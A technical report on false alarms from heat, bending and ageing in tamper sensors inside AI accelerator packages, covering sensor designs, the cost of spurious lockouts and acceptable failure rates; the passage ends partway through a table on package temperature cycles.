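# False alarms from heat, bending and ageing in tamper sensors built into AI accelerator packages

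## Package-level tamper sensors and what counts as a false alarm

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A package-level tamper sensor sits in or on the accelerator's package and reports physical intrusion such as drilling, grinding or probing. Several proposals for governing AI rely on these sensors. Under these proposals, the accelerator would keep a trustworthy record of what it has computed, or would block work that breaks an agreed rule. Its owner might then have a motive to open the package and defeat the mechanism, and the sensor is meant to disable the accelerator before the owner succeeds.

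An accelerator package heats up under load, bends as it heats, and ages, and all of this also affects the sensor. Engineers have decades of experience with tamper sensors in hardware security modules (HSMs), the protected devices in which banks and others store cryptographic keys, but little of it concerns hot chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the hardware security literature deals with low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, while AI hardware draws hundreds of watts and joins several dies in one package.

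### From the die to the cooling plate

A data-centre accelerator package is a stack of different materials. One or more large compute dies, pieces of silicon of up to about eight square centimetres each, sit at the centre, with several stacks of thin high-bandwidth memory dies beside them. Both rest on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon (or of polymer with silicon inserts) whose fine wiring joins them. Many thousands of tiny solder bumps make the connections, and an epoxy called underfill fills the gaps between the bumps and spreads the mechanical load. The interposer sits on the substrate, a thicker laminate of copper and resin that carries power and signals down to the circuit board. A metal frame around the rim (the stiffener) or a metal lid over the top keeps the assembly flat. The cooling plate, which is not part of the package and which a technician can remove, presses on the lid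 or the bare silicon, with a thermal paste or pad between them.

A sensor could go in at almost any of these layers. Within a die, the topmost wiring can act as a sensor that guards the front. Microchip's *Anti-tamper Mesh* describes wires over the whole silicon area of a programmable chip's system controller and cryptographic processor. However, assemblers mount most large dies face down, so an attacker who removes the cooling plate reaches the back first. The interposer could also house a sensor, since it can hold circuits as well as wires. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes "active" interposers, made in an older and cheaper process at a trusted factory, that monitor the traffic between dies. The same silicon could hold a sensor's measuring circuit. Wires in the substrate would guard the underside of the package, and a foil or a sensing lid would guard the top.

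The stresses on a tamper sensor depend on its position in the package. A sensor over a compute die is exposed to the die's full heat, and one near the edge of a die is strained because silicon and resin expand by different amounts.

### What each sensor measures

The most common design is a mesh, a long, dense pattern of thin wires that a drill or probe can hardly get through without cutting one wire or shorting two together. In the simplest version, a circuit sends a signal in at one end and checks what comes out at the other. *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor* (Hasan and ElKabbash, 2026) describes the state of the art as a mesh that carries randomised patterns, so that an attacker who bridges a cut must also preserve a signal he cannot predict. The check gives a nearly yes-or-no result, which moderate warmth should not change but a cracked wire will.

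A more sensitive version measures the wires' resistance and raises an alarm when it leaves a set band. Resistance follows $R = \rho L / A$ (resistivity times length, divided by cross-section), so a nick that thins a wire raises its resistance before the wire breaks. Heat also raises resistance, because copper's resistivity increases by about 0.4 per cent per degree Celsius. If a copper mesh warms from 30 °C to 90 °C under load, its resistance rises by nearly a quarter without any tampering. Designers can cancel much of this effect by comparing two halves of the mesh, but this works less well when one half lies over a hot compute die and the other over memory.

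A capacitive mesh measures the coupling between wires that do not touch. For two facing plates, the capacitance is $C = \varepsilon A / d$, where $A$ is the facing area, $d$ is the gap and $\varepsilon$ is a property of the insulator between them. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) examines a foil of this type that wraps around a whole circuit board. The foil has two layers of electrodes between two shielding layers, creating many small capacitances to measure. A drill destroys some of them and disturbs others. Bending changes $d$, and heat and moisture change $\varepsilon$, so the capacitances used to detect drilling also change in ordinary use.

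Reflected-pulse monitoring, or time-domain reflectometry, sends a very short pulse down a wire and records the echoes from every irregularity along it. The echoes form a fingerprint of that particular mesh. Götte and Scheuermann (2025), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, built such a circuit from less than €10 of components. Its time resolution is better than 200 picoseconds, which is enough to separate echoes from points roughly 1.5 centimetres apart on an ordinary circuit board. Their classifier caught several attacks, including an oscilloscope probe and micro-soldering, with no false negatives, but a detector that misses no attacks can still raise false alarms.

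Radio sensing applies a similar principle to the open space inside an enclosure. A transmitter broadcasts, a receiver records how the waves bounce and spread, and an intruding object changes the pattern. This method needs a cavity, which a server chassis has but a package filled with epoxy mostly lacks.

Hasan and ElKabbash propose an optical sensor instead. A small laser in the package would reflect a beam off a buried layer, and the reflected beam would shift sideways by 5.3 nanometres for every nanometre of material an attacker removed. They estimate a detection limit of about 28 nanometres, assuming the detector can locate the beam to within 150 nanometres. A change in refractive index that they equate to a temperature swing of about 364 °C in the sensing layer barely affected the result, and neither did a tilt of one degree in either direction. The design is a promising way to avoid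 false alarms from heat, but the evidence comes entirely from simulations that varied one quantity at a time, whereas a working package heats, bends and shifts the laser's wavelength all at once.

The remaining sensors detect the conditions of an attack. A light sensor in a sealed package should register no light until someone opens the package. Temperature sensors guard against two methods described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns*: freezing memory to preserve its contents and heating a chip until it malfunctions. Voltage sensors detect glitches, brief disturbances of the supply that can make a chip skip a security check. Temperature and voltage sensors are awkward to use in an accelerator because its power changes greatly and suddenly during normal work.

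Some sensors with no security purpose could help explain a suspicious reading. *Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (2026) reviews diode-based thermometers that map heat inside a package and piezoresistive gauges that track its bending in the soldering oven. If a tamper circuit could also read these sensors, it could check whether a shift in its own mesh matches the heat and strain measured at the same time.

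### Enrolment, monitoring and keys

Apart from the plain continuity check, nearly all of these methods compare later readings with a normal reading recorded in advance, a step called enrolment. If the enrolled value is $x_0$ and the reading at time $t$ is $x(t)$, the simplest rule raises an alarm when $|x(t) - x_0| > T$ for some threshold $T$. Drift is any change in the reading caused by temperature, humidity, mechanical stress or age. It moves the reading away from $x_0$ without any tampering, so a smaller further change can trigger the alarm. Soldering a package to its board heats it and changes the stresses in it, so a value enrolled before soldering reflects a different mechanical state.

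A circuit in a traditional HSM monitors the mesh continuously and erases the secret keys (zeroisation) when a reading crosses the threshold. The circuit therefore needs power from the day the device leaves a trusted factory, including in the warehouse and in transit, so it usually has a battery.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery because it derives the key from the mesh. In the foil that Maringer and Hiller analyse, the capacitances vary randomly from one foil to the next. At enrolment, the circuit measures each capacitance and assigns it to one of a few intervals (eight if each capacitance is to yield three bits). It also stores public "helper data" that record how far each value lay from the middle of its interval. At every later power-up, it measures again, applies the helper data, and uses an error-correcting code to repair a limited number of mistakes. This recovers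 the original key if most of the capacitances still agree with enrolment, but fails if someone has drilled through the foil, because too many then disagree. Maringer and Hiller calculate that a practical case needs at least 459 capacitances for 128-bit security.

They also give the reliability that designers aim for, which is a correct key with a probability above $1 - 10^{-6}$, or even $1 - 10^{-9}$. These are targets, not field results. The analysis behind the 459 figure concentrates on random measurement noise, on the grounds that designers can compensate for many predictable effects, such as temperature. That compensation is the main difficulty in an accelerator package.

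A PUF check at power-up may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, while active sensing can respond in about a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a circuit that first derives the key from the enclosure, then switches to continuous monitoring and deletes the key and any decrypted data if it detects tampering. They distinguish this from the memory-cell PUFs already in many chips, which do not protect the rest of the chip. *InterPUF* (2026) puts a PUF based on signal delays into the interposer, but its purpose is to authenticate the dies, and its tests are simulations.

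A continuous monitor can raise a false alarm in the middle of a training run, and if it erases the only copy of a key, the key is still lost after the package cools. With a PUF, the false alarm comes when the machine starts, perhaps because the package is cold and the factory enrolled the PUF when it was warm. The failed attempt erases nothing, so a second attempt at a different temperature may succeed.

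### False alarms and their origins

A false alarm is a tamper signal that occurs without tampering, even if the sensor is working correctly. For example, a temperature detector may accurately report extreme heat after a coolant pump fails, or a technician may trigger an alarm by straining the package while refitting a cooling plate. It is also a false alarm when a PUF yields no key from an intact package, although no alarm circuit has fired, because the rest of the system cannot distinguish this failure from an attack.

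A missed detection is the opposite error, in which real tampering produces no tamper signal. Hasan and ElKabbash note that operating variations can trigger false alarms, and that widening the threshold to accommodate them makes the sensor less sensitive to real attacks. Both error rates depend on the threshold, so a claim about one means little without the other.

A spurious lockout is a false alarm that disables the accelerator, temporarily or permanently. Whether a false alarm causes a lockout depends on how the designers set the system to respond. If the system only logs the alarm, someone loses a few minutes dealing with it.

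False alarms have three origins, and they call for different remedies:

- **Reversible drift.** The reading moves with temperature, humidity or load and comes back when they do. The sensor is sound, and better compensation or a second reading may remove the alarm.
- **Permanent damage to the sensor.** Repeated heating and bending crack a mesh wire or peel two layers apart. Waiting does not help, and the break may look just like a cut.
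- **Faults in the electronics or power supply.** The mesh is intact, but a flat battery, a noisy supply, a failing reference voltage or a bad joint between the mesh and its measuring circuit corrupts the reading.

Ageing belongs partly to each of the first two. A polymer that slowly hardens gives a working sensor a lasting offset, which re-enrolment could correct for if the security rules allow it. Research on PUF foils focuses mostly on the foil. Maringer and Hiller, for example, list only noise, ageing, temperature and humidity as disturbances. A designer who allows only for these leaves out the measuring circuit, which in an accelerator may sit in the same hot package as the mesh.

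### The enclosure proposal of 2025

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is the fullest public discussion of tamper sensing for AI accelerators. It describes a system that would let AI developers prove claims about how they use their accelerators without revealing the work itself. A "guarantee processor" observes the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for claims about past use. For binding promises about future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through, using options such as fuses, overvoltage or a thin reactive layer. Infrequent false positives are one of the 25 design goals, but the paper doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

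The enclosure could hold a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or, at the extreme, a whole data centre. A chip-sized enclosure leaves less surface to attack, can be added early in the supply chain, and would probably force an attacker to use advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, but it needs the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier.

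Larger enclosures are quicker to design and can follow standard tray and rack dimensions, but they are harder to maintain. The more accelerators there are behind one seal, the more likely it is that one will fail and need attention, and for security the seal should never be opened. A single breach also exposes everything inside. Although Petrie and Aarne do not spell this out, a false alarm from a rack-sized enclosure could similarly disable every accelerator in the rack.

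Heat, however, limits what can sit between the chip and its cooling plate. Petrie and Aarne take 1,200 watts as the output of one chip, Nvidia's B200. A barrier in that position must conduct all of this heat, so they require it to be very thin and very conductive. The temperature drop across a layer is $\Delta T = Pt/(kA)$, where $P$ is the power, $t$ the thickness, $k$ the thermal conductivity and $A$ the area. If 1,200 watts pass through a layer 0.1 millimetres thick and 16 square centimetres in area, about the size of two large dies, the drop is about 375 °C in an ordinary polymer ($k$ about 0.2 watts per metre per degree), which is far too much for a working chip. In silicon it is under 1 °C, not counting the joints. Much of the evidence on capacitive sensing comes from polymer foils, which therefore cannot simply be placed on top of an accelerator die. They could go around the sides,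 underneath, or outside the cooling plate. In the last case, the coolant pipes must pass through the barrier, or a heat exchanger must carry the heat across it.

### Accelerators on sale in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no maker of data-centre accelerators is publicly known to sell one with package-level tamper sensors. The security features that makers advertise address other attacks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors, encrypts every bus, according to VentureBeat. That protects data in transit between chips but does not detect someone drilling into a package. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It calls for tamper protection over compute cores and accelerator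 memory, and leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment. The lack of public information is weak evidence that accelerators have no such sensors, since makers of secure hardware commonly keep their sensors secret.

The nearest product is AMD's Versal TR line, announced in November 2026. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD bonds a protection die with sensors to the main compute die, shielding its entire back, and that the device will not boot if someone tampers with the protection die or removes it. This is package-level sensing in silicon, the material that the heat calculation favours. But the line extends AMD's AI Edge series of adaptable chips and is aimed at customers in defence, infrastructure and finance. Its chips are not kilowatt-class training accelerators. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware,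 according to a hiring notice by jonathan h. Until sensors of either sort are in service on large accelerators, nobody can measure their false-alarm rate in the field, so estimates have to start from the heat, strain and ageing that the package imposes.

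## What a spurious lockout costs and how rare it must be

Designers can set a limit on false lockouts before anyone has measured the rate, because the limit depends on what a lockout costs and how often accelerators already fail. At late-2026 prices, a reasonable limit for permanent lockouts is about 0.01 per cent per accelerator per year, or one accelerator in 2,000 over a five-year life. For lockouts that the operator can reverse within a day, the limit is about 0.05 per cent a year. Both limits depend on several assumptions and become much stricter if one alarm can disable a whole tray or rack.

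### The accelerator and its replacement

A permanent lockout destroys the value of the package. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated in June 2026 that each of the 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI accelerator) in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack costs about $55,000 (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). The high-bandwidth memory inside the packages costs another $1.09 million per rack, or about $15,000 per package, so an operator who loses a package loses about $70,000 of parts. Bernstein used the memory price it expects in 2027, $53 per gigabyte. At the June 2026 price of $16.60, the loss would be about $60,000.

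Analysts estimate that a Blackwell Ultra rack costs about $4 million and that the coming Rubin Ultra rack will cost about $21 million (MPAK, 2026, *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*).

Manufacturers solder the package to a board, so a repairer may have to replace the whole board. The rack holds 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two central processors, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). If a board carries two GPUs, one central processor and that processor's memory, it costs about $170,000 at Bernstein's prices. A whole tray with its storage costs about $400,000.

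A warranty might cover the part, but warranties commonly exclude tampering, and a lockout indicates tampering even when it is false. The operator might have to prove that nobody touched the accelerator. It is safer to assume that the operator pays the full price of the part. If the manufacturer pays instead, it bears the loss.

The operator also loses the use of the accelerator until a replacement is running. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the implied rent of a B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, as $10.85 an hour in the week to 28 November 2026. At that rate, an idle B300 costs about $260 a day, or $7,800 over 30 days. A Rubin GPU is faster and should rent for more, so these figures are probably low.

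Nvidia's own revenue figure implies a higher value. On an earnings call, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, described a one-gigawatt data centre earning nearly $50 billion a year (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会*). Bernstein estimates that such a site holds 3,557 racks, so each GPU would earn about $22 an hour, twice the B300's rent. Kress's figure was an illustration, and Nvidia has an interest in making its chips look profitable.

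Rents could also rise or fall a lot. Kress said B300 rents had risen more than 60 per cent since launch, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

Replacement time depends mostly on whether the operator keeps spares. A technician could install an on-site spare within a day, but an operator without one has to wait for parts. Kress said that large cloud companies took about a month to bring Vera Rubin systems into use, compared with two months for the previous generation. That is the time to install whole systems, so it is only a rough guide to the wait for one part, but 30 days is a reasonable assumption. The labour costs assumed here, $2,000 for a replacement and $200 for a remote check, are guesses, but even a tenfold error would hardly change the total cost of a permanent lockout.

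### The interrupted training job

The largest loss may fall on accelerators that have no fault. In synchronous training, thousands of GPUs work in step, and one failure stops them all. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats the work done since then.

Engineers at Meta measured stalls of up to 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). During a stall, the system has to find a replacement GPU, rebuild the connections between all the others (about 200 seconds), load the checkpoint and get through a slow first step. If each GPU is worth $10.85 an hour, a 10-minute stall costs about $181,000. Assuming the job saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes, it also repeats five minutes of work on average, which costs another $90,000. One interruption then costs about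 $271,000, nearly four times the price of the package that caused it.

More frequent checkpoints would reduce the repeated work, but saving them costs money too. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts the cost of hourly checkpoints at more than $4,000 a day on a cluster of just 512 GPUs.

Meta limits these losses by dividing the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each training on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, copying the current state from the others while they keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes, which lowers the cost of an interruption to about $54,000.

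Few jobs are this large. At the same rent, losing 15 minutes of a 1,000-GPU job costs the operator about $2,700. Locking out a GPU that answers users' requests may cost even less, because other machines can take over its traffic. The cost of interrupted work therefore ranges from almost nothing to more than a quarter of a million dollars, depending on what the accelerator was doing at the time.

### Erased secrets

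If copies of the erased keys exist elsewhere, the operator can reload them during the repair. If the only key to a set of encrypted checkpoints was inside the package, the checkpoints are lost too. A job on 100,000 GPUs uses about $26 million of computing a day, so losing even one day's progress would cost far more than the hardware. Operators can avoid this risk by keeping another copy of such keys outside the package.

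The key that identifies the accelerator is harder to replace, since a copy kept outside the package would let someone else impersonate the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that without the key derived from its enclosure, a device can no longer sign certificates about its work. The chip may still compute, but a data centre that has to prove what its accelerators have done can't use it. If the rules forbid a new enrolment, erasing this key amounts to a permanent lockout.

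The table adds up the costs, excluding the loss of irreplaceable secrets. The low totals apply if the repairer replaces only the package and the job uses Meta's faster recovery. The high totals apply if the repairer installs a new board, two GPUs sit idle and the job needs a full restart.

| Loss | Reversible lockout (one day) | Permanent lockout (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Package or board | none | $70,000–170,000 |
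| Idle time of the locked accelerator | $260 | $7,800–16,000 |
| Labour (assumed) | $200 | $2,000 |
| Stopped job on 100,000 GPUs | $54,000–271,000 | $54,000–271,000 |
| Total | about $55,000–270,000 | about $135,000–460,000 |
| Total with no large job running | about $500 | about $80,000–190,000 |

The last row shows that, outside the largest training jobs, a permanent lockout costs at least 160 times as much as one the operator can clear in a day.

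### How often accelerators fail already

Hardware failures have interrupted large training runs for years. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta's OPT-175B run, on 992 GPUs of the older A100 type, needed more than 105 restarts, or one every 14 hours. In 2024, Meta reported training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs.

For a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. High-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, at 23 per cent. Faulty GPU computation was once the leading cause, but Meta had reduced it to 7 per cent, partly by quickly removing GPUs that malfunctioned. Faults inside the package (memory, computation and the thermal interface) made up nearly a third of the total, or about 3.3 per 100 GPUs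 per year.

The failure rate per GPU may be higher in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, while scaling up the 32,000-GPU rate would predict one every 50 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that network link failures alone would stop such a cluster within half an hour, but this assumes that each link fails once in five years. Alibaba's links failed far less often, at a rate of 0.057 per cent a month, or about 0.7 per cent a year, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

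Other operators' figures are broadly similar. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5 per cent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If IBM's rates and the reduced BlueLM rate refer to servers with eight GPUs each, they come to between 3 and 8 failures per 100 GPUs per year.

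Most of these failures don't destroy an accelerator, so they are a poor comparison for a permanent lockout. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that a restart on the same hardware can fix from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. A restart was enough for 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and for 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. These shares differ widely and cover every kind of failure, not just package faults. If they apply to Meta's package faults, between 0.9 and 2.6 per cent of packages a year need more than a restart. Some of those need only a reset, so 1 per cent a year is a reasonable assumption for packages that leave service.

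Newer accelerators are not necessarily more reliable. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100 GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Rubin packages have even more, but they have been shipping in volume for only a few months, which is too short to measure a yearly failure rate.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

If each accelerator has a probability $p$ of a false lockout in a year, a fleet of $N$ accelerators will have $Np$ false lockouts a year on average. If lockouts are independent, the chance that a group of $n$ accelerators has at least one in a year is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The table applies these formulas to 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72, using the costs above and assuming that every lockout interrupts a job that spans the fleet.

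| Rate per accelerator per year | Lockouts a year | Chance of at least one in a rack | Yearly cost if reversible | Yearly cost if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 7% | $5.5–27 million | $13–46 million |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.7% | $0.55–2.7 million | $1.3–4.6 million |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.07% | $55,000–270,000 | $135,000–460,000 |

At a spurious lockout rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the operator would deal with a lockout about every four days, and about 30 per cent of the racks would have at least one over five years. The increase in the number of interruptions alone would be barely noticeable. The fleet already has a failure every 18 minutes, which stops it about 29,000 times a year, and 100 lockouts would add a third of one per cent.

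If 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 packages leaves service each year, 100 spurious permanent lockouts would raise the annual loss from 1,000 packages to 1,100. The operator would have to spend noticeably more on spares, and would be throwing away sound hardware.

### Setting the limit

An operator can set a limit by allowing false lockouts to add no more than 1 per cent to existing failures of the same kind. With 1 per cent of packages leaving service each year, permanent lockouts must stay below 0.01 per cent a year. In a fleet of 100,000, that is 10 losses on top of 1,000, fewer than the year-to-year variation from chance alone (about 30). The comparison for reversible lockouts is interruptions of every kind, which number at least 10 per 100 GPUs per year, so their limit is 0.1 per cent a year. The 1 per cent share is a judgement, and accepting 5 per cent instead would make both limits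 five times higher.

The other way is to cap the yearly cost. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that developers would typically find a cost increase of 1–2 per cent significant, and that this threshold would rise to 5 per cent if regulation required the mechanism and 20 per cent with high-level support. Bernstein's figures for a one-gigawatt site, $7.9 billion a year in depreciation and $1.3 billion in electricity, come to about $36,000 per accelerator per year. A fleet of 100,000 therefore costs about $3.6 billion a year, and 1 per cent of that is $36 million. This sum has to cover the whole mechanism, including the sensors, the extra processors and the design work. If a tenth of it is allowed for false lockouts, their cost is capped at $3.6 million a year.

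That allows 8 to 27 permanent lockouts, or 0.008 to 0.027 per cent of the fleet. It also allows about 65 reversible lockouts, or 0.065 per cent, with Meta's faster recovery, but only 13 with a full restart. The figure of 65 is more realistic, because an operator whose job fails every 18 minutes has good reason to adopt the faster method.

For permanent lockouts, both methods give a limit of roughly 0.01 per cent a year. For reversible lockouts, the cost cap is stricter, and rounding it down gives 0.05 per cent a year. Companies usually write off servers over four to six years. Over a five-year life, the limits become 0.05 per cent for permanent lockouts and 0.25 per cent for reversible ones. Both limits cover false alarms from all causes. A sensor that takes one reading a second takes about 158 million in five years, so its error rate per reading must be far lower.

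Meta's data are weak evidence that 0.01 per cent is achievable. Meta attributed just one of the 678 interruptions it listed to the GPU's thermal interface and sensor. The interruption rate suggests the job ran for about 74 days, so this was one event in roughly 6,500 GPU-years, or 0.015 per cent a year. But with only one event, the true rate could easily be five times higher, and a temperature sensor is much simpler than a tamper mesh.

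### When one alarm disables a tray or a rack

Suppose that every package has its own sensor, but any alarm permanently disables the whole rack. If each sensor has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 97 racks annually. At $9.1 million each, that is nearly $900 million, or a quarter of what the fleet costs to own and run. Each accelerator is exposed to 72 sensors instead of one, so each sensor's false-alarm rate must be 72 times lower to keep the accelerator's own risk at 0.01 per cent. The cost cap also allows fewer false alarms, because it would cover the loss of about seven trays a year but only one rack every two to three years.

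| One alarm permanently disables | Yearly limit per sensor, from failure rates | Yearly limit per sensor, from the cost cap |
|---|---|---|
| One package | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.027% |
| A tray of 4 | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) | 0.007% |
| A rack of 72 | 0.00014% (1 in 720,000) | 0.0004% |

The cost cap is looser here because losing a rack interrupts the training job only once. For a $21 million Rubin Ultra rack, the cap would fall to less than half the figure shown.

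If a single sensor surrounds each whole rack, the fleet has only about 1,400 sensors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent a year per sensor, each accelerator still has a 0.01 per cent annual risk of lockout. The limit per sensor can therefore stay the same, but it is harder to meet because a rack-sized barrier has more wire, more joints and openings for coolant pipes. Each false alarm also locks out a whole rack. The owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose a rack about once in seven years and could absorb the loss, but a company with only one rack would lose all its accelerators in a single false alarm.

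Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside a large enclosure so that it can stay sealed when some of them fail. A sealed rack of 72 packages would need spares, because if 1 per cent of packages need replacing each year, the rack has about an even chance of at least one failure a year. Spares don't help when an alarm locks out the whole enclosure, because it disables them too.

All these limits are averages, and real lockouts may not be spread evenly over time or across machines. If mesh wires crack mainly through wear, most lockouts will come in the last year or two of service, when the yearly rate could be several times the average. Some packages may also lock out much more often than others. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the BlueLM engineers exclude machines that have failed before, because these tend to fail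 again even after repair. An operator can likewise exclude a package that repeatedly gives reversible false alarms.

Shared causes are more dangerous because a failed coolant pump or a faulty firmware update could push many sensors past their thresholds within minutes, even if each sensor controls only its own package. A limit of 0.01 per cent a year allows a fleet of 100,000 accelerators 10 permanent lockouts annually, so one such event that locked 1,000 of them would use up 100 years' allowance.

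## Heat, bending and ageing in a large accelerator package

A sensor built into an accelerator package gets hottest when the factory solders the package, at up to 260 °C. The chip later runs at perhaps 75 to 100 °C, but service lasts for years and can heat and cool the package more than 100,000 times. To meet a limit of 0.01 per cent a year for permanent lockouts, nearly every sensor must survive both soldering and service with its wires intact.

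Manufacturers publish soldering temperatures and the results of their qualification tests (the stress tests a design must pass before volume sale). They publish much less about clamping, storage and the number of temperature swings in service, so a sensor designer has to estimate these.

### From the package factory to the data centre

*CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, assembles a package of this type. TSMC first builds the interposer by setting small silicon bridges and copper pillars in a moulding compound and adding a layer of wiring. It then solders the compute dies and memory stacks on top, fills the gaps with underfill and more moulding compound, and adds wiring and solder bumps underneath. Finally, it solders the module to a substrate and attaches a stiffener ring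 or a lid.

Solder solidifies and resins harden at high temperatures, so stress builds up as the package cools after each assembly step. A mesh in the interposer goes through nearly all of these steps, but a sensing lid goes through only the last one.

The board manufacturer heats the whole package again to solder it to the board. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package* gives a peak of 240–260 °C for this step. A board with parts on both sides usually needs two passes through the oven, and a repair may add a third.

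In *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, Hou, Lee and colleagues put 91-millimetre TSMC test packages through six soldering passes, five at 245 °C and one at 260 °C. They then cut the packages open and found no defects at the points of highest stress. This is good evidence that a large package survives soldering, but the samples were mechanical models, and a sensor's reading can shift permanently without any visible defect.

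Next, a technician clamps the cooling plate onto the package. The pressure is plausibly about 0.3 megapascals, which over 16 square centimetres of silicon gives a force of roughly 500 newtons, the weight of a 50-kilogram load. The plate presses a bowed package flatter, and uneven tightening twists it. Removing and refitting the plate changes the load again, so clamping, like soldering, can make an earlier enrolment out of date.

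In transit and storage, an unpowered package takes on the temperature and humidity around it. A range of −20 to 60 °C is a reasonable estimate for air freight and unheated warehouses. The temperature swings are few, but a battery-powered monitor has to keep working during all of them.

### Temperatures and cycles in service

Tests of cooling systems give some idea of how hot the dies get. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports TSMC's results for a test package with four compute dies and eight memory stacks. With 40 °C water and a conventional cooling plate, the package could dissipate 1.9–2.3 kilowatts with a lid and 2.5–3.0 kilowatts without one.

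Assuming TSMC stopped at a die temperature of about 100 °C, each watt warmed the dies by about 0.03 °C with the lid and 0.022 °C without it. At those rates, a 1,200-watt package with a lid would run at about 75 °C, and a 2,000-watt package would run at close to 100 °C with a lid and about 85 °C without one. These are averages, and hot spots on the dies would be warmer. For comparison, *WarPGNN* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 85 °C as the peak working temperature in its simulations of package bending.

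Stacked memory is harder to cool because heat from the bottom die must pass through all the dies above it. Ahmad and colleagues report that in Samsung's study of a package similar to Nvidia's Blackwell, heat from the GPU accounted for 13 per cent of the memory's total thermal resistance. Samsung expects the coming HBM4E memory to use 86 per cent more power than HBM3E.

Memory may also need a lower temperature limit than the compute dies. Sharma, Doppa and colleagues (2025), in *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, cap their simulated systems at 75 °C, partly because loading data from memory slows down above that. With the same set of small dies, they found that the peak temperature ranged from 75 to 102 °C depending on the layout of the connections between dies. Their system was far smaller than a data-centre accelerator, but a sensor designer can't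 assume that two packages with the same dies have the same hot spots.

The temperature also changes often. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration*, note that AI accelerators can step rapidly between near-zero and full load. They put today's most advanced dies at about 700 watts each and expect future packages to need several kilowatts.

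The dies respond to such steps almost at once. Two large dies, 16 square centimetres in total and about 0.8 millimetres thick, store only about two joules per degree Celsius. An extra 1,000 watts would heat them at nearly 500 °C per second if no heat escaped. Because heat does escape, the temperature soon levels off, but even a pause of a fraction of a second cools the silicon noticeably.

The number of larger temperature swings depends mostly on how often jobs stop. At Meta's failure rates, a job on 1,000 GPUs stops about 100 times a year, and a job on 100,000 GPUs stops about 29,000 times. Each stop lasts minutes, long enough for the dies to cool to their idle temperature. Over five years, that adds up to about 500 to 150,000 swings. Meta's method of restarting only the affected group of GPUs would cut the higher figure by a factor of ten or more.

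Smaller swings occur within each training step, as the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging data. If a step takes 10 seconds, a GPU that trains continuously for five years goes through about 16 million steps.

| Stage | Temperature or load | Number in five years of service | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package assembly | peaks of 200–260 °C | 3–6 heatings | peaks published, count estimated |
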